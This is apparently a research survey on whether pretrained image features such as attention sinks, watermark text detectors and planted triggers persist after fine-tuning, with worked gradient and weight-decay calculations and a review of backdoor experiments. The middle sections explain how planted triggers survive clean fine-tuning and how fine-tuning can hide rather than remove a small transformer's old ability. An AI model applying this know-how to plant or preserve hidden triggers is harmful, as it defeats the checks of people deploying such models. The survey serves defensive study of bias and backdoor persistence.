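They also found that sinks occur in particular heads. In DINOv2-L, a transformer trained without labels, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of pictures while heads next to them never did. L8H10 looks similar, since it favours the corner on most films while most other heads spread their attention widely.

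Sinks in vision transformers tend to fall on unimportant parts of the picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that large transformers develop a few tokens with unusually large activations, mostly on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background. These tokens lose much of the information about their own patch. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 23% of them, compared with 42% of normal tokens. But they contain more information about the whole picture. In a test on aircraft photos, a classifier could identify the aircraft model from a single one of these tokens 79% of the time, compared with 17% for a normal token. The team interprets these tokens as storage space that the network makes from patches it doesn't need.

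When the team added spare tokens called registers to the input, the unusual tokens disappeared from the image itself. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, registers move the sinks rather than eliminate them.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed most of these findings and found such tokens in some smaller models too. They also found that a patch can attract a lot of attention without having unusually large activations. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) adds that transformers trained on ImageNet spread information about the main object into background patches. By layer 8, a corner token may therefore contain information about much more than the text printed there, and a head that attends to it isn't necessarily using the text.

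*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) provides the most relevant comparison for L8H10. It studied a network of the same size and design, also trained with labels on the large version of ImageNet, and averaged its attention over 5,000 photographs. In the middle and later layers, many heads shared the same sparse, repeating attention patterns, which seemed to have no spatial meaning. So heads in this kind of network can favour particular positions for reasons unrelated to what is there. Running L8H10 on ordinary photographs would show whether it favours the top left corner even without X-rays or printed text.

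The sink explanation fits the grey square result, in which the square gave the head nine uniform patches and drew more attention than the text did. It also fits the finding that removing the head did not change the diagnoses. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar result for models that combine pictures and language, where removing a sink shifted attention elsewhere but barely changed the answers.

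Other observations fit less well. Sinks usually fall on patches that resemble their surroundings, yet affected X-rays had more contrast in the corner, and inpainting the text usually reduced attention there. L8H10's attention is also less concentrated than that of a clear sink. Fesser and colleagues prove that if a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on one token and its output is no larger than δ, the size of that token's value is at most

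(δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)

where V is the size of the largest value. With 99% of the attention on one token and an output of zero, the limit is about 0.01·V, so the value must be tiny. L8H10's strongest reported weight is 0.346, which gives a limit of about 1.9·V. That is no restriction at all, because no value can be larger than V. The head's attention weights alone therefore can't establish that it takes nothing from the corner.

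The preprint doesn't report the values of the corner tokens, which would settle that point. Another test would be to add a register, an extra token that the head could attend to instead of the corner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that a network can use registers without retraining. If L8H10's attention moved from the corner to the register and the diagnoses stayed the same, the sink explanation would become much more likely.

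The redundant storage explanation can also be tested. If other components still carry the text signal after the head is removed, removing the text itself should change the diagnoses, even though removing the head does not. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted X-rays needed for this test but used them only to measure attention.

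## Do the fine-tuned model's predictions still respond to these features?

The most direct test is to add a pattern to some pictures and count how many predictions change. Neither of the studies that looked for surviving detectors in X-ray models did this, but Salman and colleagues did it with everyday photographs. They tested patterns they had planted in the pretraining data, biases they had exaggerated by selecting pictures, and biases that ImageNet already contains. The planted patterns allow the cleanest comparisons, while the biases already in ImageNet most resemble real watermarks.

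### Attack success rate and the clean comparison

For the planted patterns, the team measured the attack success rate. Let C be the classifier, x a picture whose correct label is y, and T(x) the same picture with the trigger added. Then

attack success rate = P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y)

The attack success rate is the probability that the model mislabels a picture with the trigger added, given that it labels the picture correctly without it. Suppose a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, but mislabels 1,800 of those 9,000 when a yellow square appears on them. The attack success rate is 1,800 / 9,000, or 20%. The 1,000 pictures that the model mislabeled without the square don't count.

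A rate of 20% doesn't show that the model learned about yellow squares during pretraining, because the square covers part of the picture and looks out of place, which might cause any model to make more mistakes. Salman and colleagues therefore pretrained a second model on ImageNet without the squares and adapted it in the same way. If the square turned 450 of that model's 9,000 correct answers into errors, its rate would be 5%, and the planted bias would account for roughly the other 15 percentage points. This is a tighter control than a model trained from scratch, because the two pretrained models differ only in whether their source dataset contained squares.

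The attack success rate misses any effect too small to change the predicted class. It also depends on the task, because a small effect changes more predictions among 500 similar bird species than among ten very different classes. Rates from two target datasets are therefore hard to compare unless each has its own clean baseline.

### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

The team added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. The method comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker usually marks random pictures and relabels them all as one class. Keeping the correct labels makes the square more like the carton watermark, which also appears on correctly labelled pictures.

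Salman and colleagues then adapted the pretrained network, a ResNet-18, to tasks whose training pictures had no yellow squares. The study uses eleven target datasets, the smallest with 2,040 training pictures of flowers and the largest with 75,750 of food. With fixed-feature transfer, averaged over five runs, adding the square consistently caused more errors in networks pretrained on pictures with the square than in networks pretrained without it. Salman and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues had earlier planted a trigger in a stop-sign dataset and found that fine-tuned detectors still responded to it.

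Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The paper plots the attack success rates without listing them, and its text says only that the bias transferred "to a lesser extent".

That result is for ResNet-18, which may be unusually vulnerable. An appendix reports the same experiment with several other standard architectures, using CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes) as the target. With fixed features, the bias transferred in all the architectures. With full fine-tuning, the other networks all seemed more resistant to the square than ResNet-18. The rest of the paper uses ResNet-18, so its results for full fine-tuning may overstate how much bias other networks would keep.

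The team used the same training settings for full fine-tuning as for training the last layer alone, and settings that changed the weights more might have erased more of the bias. The frozen networks kept their weights fixed but still updated their normalisation statistics, the running averages a network uses to rescale its activations. A detector could therefore respond a little differently after adaptation even though none of its weights had changed.

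### How common the pattern is in the source dataset

The team also varied the share of pretraining pictures that had a square. A larger share made the source model more sensitive to squares, but this trend disappeared after adaptation. Networks pretrained with few squares still responded to them, and pretraining with more squares did not consistently strengthen the response.

Salman and colleagues conclude that the strength of the correlation between the square and the label does not affect the adapted model's sensitivity. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because they varied how many dog pictures had a square but never put one on a picture of anything else. A square therefore always predicted "dog" reliably. Many real watermarks appear on pictures from more than one class, and the experiment doesn't show whether a less reliable cue transfers as easily.

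Even so, a pattern can be rare in the source dataset and still affect the adapted model. This matters for the carton watermark because "carton" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so watermarked cartons make up at most about 0.1% of the dataset. The missing trend also suggests that a developer can't choose the safest pretrained network just by measuring which one responds least to a watermark, because that network may not respond least after adaptation.

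### Adding the square to the target dataset

In the experiments so far, the target data contained no squares, so training never penalised a response to them. The team next added the square to the target dataset at random, equally often in every class, so it carried no information about the label. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but some of it remained with frozen features.

A likely reason is that a new last layer can only change how much each unit counts toward the prediction. Suppose one unit responds to both yellow petals and yellow squares. If a flower classifier uses that unit to detect petals, the last layer can't remove the response to squares without also removing the response to petals. Full fine-tuning can also change what the unit responds to.

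The experiment does not cover parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small set of the weights. It is still unknown whether balanced data would correct a bias in a model adapted that way.

### People beside dogs, and gender in faces

Real biases rarely resemble a yellow square, so the team also tested cues that occur naturally in photographs. Salman and colleagues first trained a network to tell cats from dogs on everyday scenes from MS-COCO, using pictures in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They trained a comparison network on pictures without people. They then fine-tuned the networks on 485 new pictures of each animal, also without people. The network trained on the biased pictures was still highly sensitive to people, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.

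Before fine-tuning, the comparison network also responded slightly to pictures of people, though it had not been trained on any. The team suspects that other objects in those pictures caused this response. Without a comparison network, they would have counted it as part of the bias.

The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task was to tell old faces from young ones, and the team controlled how many men and women were in each group:

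| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Source, balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, half women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In the biased source dataset, 80% of the men are old but only 20% of the women. In all three target datasets, half of the women are old, and so are half of any men, so gender does not help to predict age. Networks pretrained on the biased faces nevertheless remained more sensitive to gender than networks pretrained on the balanced ones. This held for all three target datasets and for both ways of adapting the network. (The main text describes one chart as showing a target dataset with equal numbers of men and women, while the appendix says the chart shows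 the 80% dataset. The appendix reports both, and the conclusion is the same.)

Full fine-tuning on balanced data therefore corrected the response to the yellow square but not the response to gender. This may be because gender affects much of a face, including hair and skin, which a network must also use to judge age. The yellow square doesn't overlap with any useful features, so ignoring it loses little useful information. If so, a watermark should behave more like the square than like gender.

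The source and target tasks in both tests were also the same, which is unusual for transfer learning. A network that has learned to associate men with old age needs to change very little to sort a new set of faces by age. But an X-ray classifier gets new labels, so a bias towards "carton" can't carry over as a bias towards the same label. The source datasets were small too, with at most 10,000 faces in the CelebA test, compared with more than a million pictures in ImageNet.

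### Biases that ImageNet already contains

In their last set of experiments, Salman and colleagues pretrained on ordinary ImageNet without planting any features. They looked for features that are associated with one ImageNet class and easy to overlay on an image, and chose a yellow circle for "tennis ball" and a wire pattern for "chainlink fence". To check that these were biases of the source model, they added each pattern to all the ImageNet images and confirmed that its predictions shifted towards the expected class.

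They then added the patterns to test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has no class for tennis balls or fences. Its ten classes are equally common in the test set, so a model unaffected by the pattern would assign about 10% of the pictures to each class. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 came close to this. The predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards one class, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.

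The same contrast appeared with other target datasets. The fence pattern skewed the predictions of networks adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle skewed those of networks adapted to aircraft, birds, scenes and CIFAR-100. A hat, which ImageNet networks associate with "cowboy hat", also shifted predictions on CIFAR-10. None of these features affected the corresponding networks trained from scratch.

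These results show that an inherited detector can change predictions in a task that has no related label. The adapted network has no "tennis ball" class, but the units that respond to yellow circles still have weights in the new last layer, and those weights determine which class's score rises. Chinese characters on an X-ray could likewise raise the score for any finding, for no medical reason. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that fine-tuning may never correct a response to a pattern that is missing from the target data.

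The controls are weaker here than in the yellow-square experiment. The team did not pretrain a network on ImageNet without tennis balls and fences, so it compared the pretrained networks with ones trained from scratch, which differ in many other ways. A pretrained network might assign any strange-looking picture to the same class. Adding an unfamiliar pattern, such as a purple triangle, would test this. If it shifted predictions towards one class just as much, the shift would have little to do with tennis balls.

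### How closely the tests resemble a watermark

The question about watermarks concerns a pattern that a network learned from ordinary ImageNet, that has no connection with the new labels, and that consists of writing. None of the four kinds of bias in the study has all of these properties:

| Added or selected feature | Already in the source dataset | New labels after adaptation | Tested on the same picture with and without it | Writing |
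|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No, planted | Yes | Yes | No |
| People beside dogs | Yes, but exaggerated | No | No | No |
| Gender in faces | Yes, but exaggerated | No | No | No |
| Tennis ball, fence, hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The tennis-ball and fence tests come closest to answering this question. Text detectors come from the same pretraining as tennis-ball detectors, so it is reasonable to expect similar behaviour, but the tennis-ball test does not show this directly. The yellow-square test is evidence by analogy that a pattern can affect predictions through pretraining alone, and its clean comparison makes this conclusion more secure than the one about tennis balls. The tests with people and faces are more distant analogies because the labels stayed the same and the tests compared different photographs. For example, a photograph of a dog with its owner differs from one of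 a dog alone in more than the owner's presence.

Kauffmann and colleagues did test writing. In their truck experiment, they compared CLIP with three other pretrained networks of the same design, ResNet-50. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned without labels or captions, by matching altered versions of the same picture, and the fourth network learned from labels. The team froze all four and ran the same test with the added logo on each:

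| Pretrained network | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, with logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Some ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks already contain logos, so any of the classifiers could have learned to use them from the target data. But all four classifiers had the same target data, and only CLIP's accuracy fell by more than a point, so the difference came from pretraining. When the team removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, which is good evidence that the response to text caused the drop in accuracy.

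The supervised network is more relevant to the ImageNet watermark, and it lost only 0.6 points. This suggests that text detectors from ordinary supervised pretraining may have little effect on a new classifier's accuracy. However, the test covered only one logo and eight classes of truck. Li and colleagues' Chinese watermark lowered a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy far more, though they tested the original ImageNet classifier and not an adapted one.

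The X-ray classifier that the same team built on PubMedCLIP made errors consistent with responding to writing. Of the 70 test X-rays labelled negative for COVID-19, 25 came from the collection that also contained the COVID-19 cases, and 45 came from a separate collection. The classifier wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 and none of the 45. The COVID-19 films often have similar annotations, which could explain the false alarms. But the two collections also differ in other ways, including how old the films are, so the difference in error rates doesn't establish that the writing caused the errors.

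### Tests on newer encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated the yellow-square or tennis-ball experiments on the image encoders (the parts of models that turn pictures into representations) of 2025 and 2026. Recent work mostly measures what the representations contain or tests related biases.

A classifier built on a frozen CLIP-type encoder has access to information about writing in the image. *Dyslexify* describes training a linear classifier on the encoder's output to identify the wrong class name printed on each picture. The classifier's accuracy was above 99% for every model tested, from small to very large. A new last layer is also a linear classifier, so it could use the same information, but whether it does depends on the weights it learns for its own task.

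Watermarks also affect how CLIP models group pictures. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) divided the representations of several thousand photographs of people into six clusters, separately for each of 29 CLIP models, and looked for groups of at least 100 photographs that stayed together in all the models. One of the five groups found consisted of watermarked photographs. The watermark may not be the only reason they cluster, because these photographs may be alike in other ways, for instance if many come from the same picture agencies.

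Less visible traces have a similar effect. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the camera model and image compression influence which pictures an encoder treats as similar. These traces can change the results of a search for similar pictures. This is evidence that irrelevant properties can affect an encoder's output, but it doesn't show that a classifier fine-tuned for another task would respond to them.

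*SpurLens* (2025) tested a newer encoder, the one inside Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output to recognise objects, then compared their accuracy on the 100 pictures with the strongest spurious cues and the 100 with the weakest. The gap varied greatly between classes, but on average it was about as large as in the full model, which suggests that much of the full model's bias comes from its encoder. However, the classifiers were trained on ImageNet pictures in which the cues already appear with the objects, so part of the gap may come from this new training data.

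The strongest evidence against the idea that bias simply transfers comes from a study of social biases in CLIP. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues chose ten CLIP models with similar general performance but different levels of bias, and built a system for answering questions and writing captions on top of each. They kept the CLIP model and the language model frozen and trained only a small network between them. They then tested whether more biased CLIP models produced more biased systems. None of the 28 correlations between measures of bias in the CLIP models and in the resulting systems was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

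With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also tested whether the adapted model's bias varies with the pretrained model's bias, while Salman and colleagues tested whether bias transfers at all. If all ten systems inherited the same amount of bias, the correlation would be zero even though every one of them was biased. Similarly, the adapted networks in the yellow-square experiment responded to the square, but not more strongly when the source dataset had contained more squares. The missing correlation is therefore compatible with bias transfer, although it does show that a pretrained model's measured bias is a poor predictor of the adapted model's bias.

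Ramos, Hirota and colleagues suggest that the systems became alike because the small network had to fit every CLIP model to the same language model. The average similarity between their representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training. That could explain why differences between the CLIP models mattered so little. But an ordinary image classifier has no frozen language model to fit, so the explanation may not apply to X-ray classifiers. A high average similarity could also hide a strong response to one rare pattern, because most pictures don't contain it.

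Other studies found that the outcome depends on the bias and the target data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but that relatively minor changes to the target data could correct them. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports slightly less position bias, which is a model's use of where things appear in a picture, in fine-tuned transformers than in those trained from scratch. The researchers speculate that a pretrained model makes less use of position because it has trouble replacing its existing position bias with the one in the new dataset.

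## Why does fine-tuning leave an unused feature in place?

Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the target images. If none of those images contains a watermark, the network's response to watermarks causes no errors there, so training does nothing to remove it. Salman and colleagues state this argument precisely for a single-layer classifier, and a similar argument applies to a detector unit that is inactive on every target image. Real networks only partly meet the conditions of either argument, so whether the response persists also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the network in practice.

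### A classifier with one layer

Take a classifier that multiplies each number in a picture x by a weight and adds up the results. The sum, w·x, is the score, and the function σ turns it into a probability:

σ(w·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The label y is 1 for a positive picture and 0 for a negative one. At each step, training computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss (the measure of error) rises fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for one picture is

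gradient = (σ(w·x) − y)·x

The part in brackets is a single number, the gap between the predicted probability and the label. The gradient is therefore always a multiple of the picture itself, and after any number of steps the weights are

w(after) = w(before) + c₁·x₁ + c₂·x₂ + … + cₙ·xₙ

for some numbers c₁, …, cₙ. All the sums that the target pictures can form in this way make up their span. If a pattern v is orthogonal to every target picture, meaning that v·x = 0 for each of them, then w(after)·v equals w(before)·v. The response to the pattern never changes, however long training lasts.

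For example, suppose an X-ray consists of two numbers. The first measures how cloudy the lungs are compared with the average, and the second is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if not. Pretraining left the weights at (1, 3), and no target X-ray has a watermark. A cloudy X-ray (0.5, 0) with the label 1 gets a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. Its gradient is (0.62 − 1)·(0.5, 0) = (−0.19, 0), so the training step raises the first weight and leaves the second at 3.

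Suppose the weights are (4, 3) when fine-tuning ends:

| X-ray | Score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, no watermark (−0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Clear lungs, watermark (−0.5, 1) | +1 | 0.73 |

The watermark turns a correct negative into a false positive. Testing on more X-rays from the target dataset would not reveal the problem, because none of them has the watermark and the weight of 3 is always multiplied by 0.

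### When a pattern lies outside the span

Salman and colleagues assume that the target dataset has fewer pictures than there are numbers in each picture, which guarantees that some directions lie outside the span of the pictures. A 224 × 224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 numbers. Their smallest target dataset has 2,040 flower pictures, which span at most 2,040 dimensions, so training can't change the response in most directions.

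CheXpert has more X-rays than the input has dimensions, so the number of images alone doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will leave any direction unchanged. But X-rays are grey, with the same value in all three colour channels, so they can span only about a third of the dimensions. A one-layer classifier fine-tuned on them would keep its response to differences between colours.

A watermark can be absent from the target dataset and still lie partly inside the span, because it covers pixels that also vary in ordinary pictures. Suppose every target picture is a multiple of (1, 1) and the watermark is (0, 1). Training can then only add the same number c to both weights, which go from (1, 3) to (1 + c, 3 + c). The response to the watermark changes from 3 to 3 + c, so it disappears if the target task requires c = −3 and grows to 5 if the task requires c = 2. Learning the task can therefore change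 the response as a side effect, but it does not generally tend to shrink it.

The argument also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common alternative, scales the step for each weight separately. If the gradient is (0.1, 0.2), Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so the step is no longer a multiple of the picture. A weight whose gradient is always zero still doesn't change, as in the two-number example, but the model's response to a pattern spread over many pixels may change.

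### How much weight decay removes

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the target images never use it. After a number of steps, an unused weight has shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

(1 − rate × decay)^steps

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0005, 0.995 of the weight remains after 10,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.001, about 0.90 remains. In the example, the second pair of settings would reduce the watermark's weight from 3 to about 2.7 and the probability for the watermarked X-ray from 0.73 to 0.67, which is still a false alarm.

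The formula is for plain gradient descent. Many recipes add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At the usual setting of 0.9, this makes the shrinkage about ten times as fast:

| Rate | Decay | Steps | Fraction left, plain | Fraction left, momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0001 | 175,000 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

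The last row uses a realistic learning rate and length of training. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Transfusion*, 2019) trained networks on CheXpert with a momentum of 0.9 and kept the learning rate at its peak of 0.0125 for 25 passes through the data. The weight decay of 0.0001 is an assumption. At that setting, a weight of 3 would fall to about 0.3, and the watermark would no longer cause a false alarm. Weight decay is therefore negligible in a short run but can remove most of an unused weight in a long one.

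Batch normalisation can cancel this effect. It rescales each unit's values by their average and spread, so halving all the weights leading into a unit also halves the average and spread, and the rescaled values stay the same. Without batch normalisation, a detector could lose most of its strength and keep the same AUC. The AUCs that Bykov and colleagues measured after fine-tuning therefore don't show that the text detectors kept their original strength.

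### What changes with more layers

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) shows that the span argument also holds within a deep network. The gradient for each fully connected or convolutional layer lies in the span of that layer's inputs, which are the activations from the layer below.

The method uses this fact to stop a network from forgetting an earlier task. It stores the main directions of the earlier task's activations in each layer and removes those directions from every later update. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) explains that, as a result, later training does not significantly alter what the network learned for the earlier task. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally protect a watermark's direction in the same way if the target images never produce activations in that direction. This protection is weaker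 because fine-tuning also changes the lower layers, so the same watermark may produce different activations afterwards.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) proves that fine-tuning a two-layer linear network doesn't change how the lower layer represents directions outside the span of the images used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does change the upper layer, which affects the output for every image.

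One example is a network with a single feature and output v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₂ is the watermark and v, b₁ and b₂ all start at 1. The target task requires an output of 4x₁, and no target image has a watermark. If training takes very small steps, v and b₁ grow together until both are 2, while b₂ stays at 1. The network's response to the watermark, v·b₂, therefore rises from 1 to 2 even though the weight that detects the watermark has not changed.

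With the lower layer frozen, v has to reach 4 by itself, and the response to the watermark also becomes 4. Full fine-tuning therefore leaves the network half as sensitive to the watermark as fixed-feature transfer does. Full fine-tuning also weakened the response to the yellow square in the planted-trigger experiments, although those networks were far more complicated.

Kumar and colleagues call such uneven changes feature distortion and regard them as harmful because their theory assumes that the pretrained features are good. A network that has learned to recognise animals in photographs should keep that ability for animals missing from the target dataset. But keeping an inherited feature is a problem when that feature is a watermark.

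### A unit that is silent on every target image

Deep networks also contain units that switch off completely. The most common type, a ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = u·x + c, and outputs

a = max(0, z)

The next layer multiplies this output by a weight w. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes when the score changes. The gradients are then

- for the outgoing weight w: g × a
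- for the incoming weights u: g × w × s × x, where s is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative

If z is negative on every target image, both a and s are always 0. The gradient of the loss is then zero for both the incoming and outgoing weights, so only weight decay can change them. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a study of backdoor attacks, uses this reasoning to explain why fine-tuning on clean images leaves the neurons of a hidden backdoor unchanged. It also describes an attack in which the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning does update those neurons.

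This argument better explains why a detector survives than why it would affect predictions. A new last layer starts with random weights, and a unit that is silent during fine-tuning keeps its initial weight. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, one common default draws these weights from between −0.031 and 0.031. If Chinese characters then raise the unit's activation from 0 to 5, the score changes by at most 0.16, which would raise a probability of 0.12 to no more than 0.14. Several such units could have a larger effect together, but their random weights would partly cancel out.

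A large shift in predictions, like the one Salman and colleagues found for yellow circles, more likely comes from units that the target images do activate. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 0.5 on pictures of frogs and almost none on other pictures, and training gives it a weight of 0.4 for "frog". The unit then adds 0.2 to the frog score of a typical frog picture. If adding a yellow circle to any picture raises the unit's activation to 5, the unit adds 2 to that picture's frog score.

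In practice, few units are likely to be completely silent. During training, batch normalisation rescales a unit's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another. Even if these numbers are 1 and −1, a unit whose values follow a bell curve is still active about 16% of the time. Many vision transformers replace ReLU with smooth functions that let a small gradient through when z is negative. Neuron 427, the detector for Latin text, was probably active on some X-rays too.

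A unit's response to text can also change when its weights don't. Raghu and colleagues point out that the averages and spreads that batch normalisation stores from ImageNet are unlikely to match medical images. Suppose text gives a unit a value of 6, and the learned shift is −1. With ImageNet's average of 2 and standard deviation of 1, the output is (6 − 2)/1 − 1 = 3. With the X-rays' average of 4 and standard deviation of 2 instead, the output is (6 − 4)/2 − 1 = 0, so the unit no longer responds to the text.

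### How far fine-tuning changes real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 to recognise 17 groups of animals. The training pictures of bears, for instance, showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test pictures from outside the training distribution showed brown bears and polar bears. During fine-tuning, the representations of pictures like those in training moved an average distance of 0.0188, while those of pictures from outside the training distribution moved 0.0167.

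As the theory predicts, the unfamiliar pictures moved less than the familiar ones, but the difference is small. In the linear network, a direction outside the span doesn't move at all, whereas here the unfamiliar pictures moved 89% as far as the familiar ones. A brown bear has a lot in common with a black bear, so training on one also changes how the network represents the other. A line of Chinese text has less in common with lung tissue, so training on lung images may change its representation less, but the experiment did not test added patterns.

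Training the last layer first and then the whole network changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Once the last layer fits the target data, few errors remain to change the lower layers. This two-stage method averaged 68.9% accuracy across ten tests with unfamiliar pictures, compared with 59.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The same stability could preserve a watermark detector, so higher accuracy on unfamiliar pictures doesn't show that a network has lost its inherited shortcuts.

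Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and several smaller networks on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, then compared their activations using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). They ran the same images through two networks and used CCA to find weighted sums of activations in a layer of one network that rise and fall with weighted sums in a layer of the other. A score of 1 means the two layers contain the same information, even if it is arranged differently.

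They conclude that large ImageNet models change little during fine-tuning, but this is true mainly of the lowest layers. One comparison shows how quickly the influence of pretraining fades in higher layers. It gives the similarity between two ResNet-50 networks after medical training:

| Part of the network | Both started from the same ImageNet weights | Each started from different random weights |
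|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 |

In the last block, networks with the same pretraining were hardly more alike than networks that shared no pretraining. This can be true even though the text detectors in DenseNet121's last feature layer survived, because CCA summarises many units at once and does not follow any single one. Raghu and colleagues also ran CCA on medical images, while Bykov and colleagues tested their two units on photographs with added text. A network could greatly change how it represents lungs or retinas and still keep its response to text.

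Large networks also changed little in their lowest layers when they started from random weights, which encoded nothing useful. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the networks having far more weights than the task requires. A feature can therefore survive fine-tuning even if the new task doesn't need it. One of the small networks, with about 2 million weights to ResNet-50's 24 million, changed more and lost some of the edge detectors it had learned from ImageNet.

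*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. Both were fine-tuned on the same seven medical datasets, and their representations became less similar to each other. This doesn't rule out persistence, because two networks can diverge even if each moves only a short way from its own starting point.

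They also compared each network with itself before and after fine-tuning. The ImageNet network changed less than the RadImageNet one, and the first-layer filters did not change significantly in either. The very low learning rate (0.00001) may have limited the changes. Pretrained features that changed less also did not bring a larger gain in diagnostic AUC, which is more evidence that features can survive without being useful.

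Even so, the two fine-tuned networks were right or wrong on the same images more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Two classifiers with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that both networks may have learned the same misleading cues from the target data. Large differences between two networks' representations therefore don't imply that their predictions depend on different features.

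### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Fine-tuning can also preserve an old feature by building on it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one setting, 99.9% of the pretraining examples for this task asked for the number of a's. The team then fine-tuned the model to count b's in strings where the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's.

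The model did well on new strings only if they followed the same rule, which suggests that it was counting the a's and adding one. When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model could count a's again. They could also still recover the number of a's from the model's intermediate activations with a simple linear classifier. They call the small added step a wrapper around the old ability.

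The result depended on the learning rate. Fine-tuning at about a hundredth of the pretraining rate left the old ability almost intact. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the linear classifier became less accurate in the setting where the model had relied on the a's, so fine-tuning had changed more than a thin wrapper around the old ability.

The team also tested models that write short stories, training them first to include plot twists and then to avoid them. One version of this second stage cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. The team then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of stories from the model that had learned twists before contained one, compared with 31% from the other model. The second stage had removed twists from most of the model's stories but left enough of the ability in place to make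 relearning faster.

These experiments used small text models, so they support a similar conclusion about image networks only by analogy. Their fine-tuning data also either used the old ability or trained against it, whereas a target dataset without watermarks neither uses a watermark detector nor trains against it. The closest parallel in medical imaging is a text detector that becomes useful during training on X-rays because the printed letters help predict the diagnosis. If a hidden text detector recovers as quickly as the old abilities did, a hospital that fine-tunes an apparently unaffected model on its own annotated X-rays could turn the detector into a shortcut within a few training steps.

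## Under what conditions does fine-tuning weaken or overwrite a feature?

The arguments for persistence are strongest for features that images in the target dataset rarely or never activate. When a feature appears in the target dataset, fine-tuning can strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Wang and Russakovsky studied which conditions determine the outcome, mostly using gender in photographs as the inherited feature. They fine-tuned every weight of a ResNet-50, so they regard their results as an upper limit on what fine-tuning can change.

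### False positive rate difference

Their main target tasks were to detect attributes in CelebA's celebrity faces, such as bags under the eyes ("Eyebags"). The false positive rate is the share of pictures without the attribute that the model wrongly labels as having it. The measure of bias is

difference = false positive rate for women − false positive rate for men

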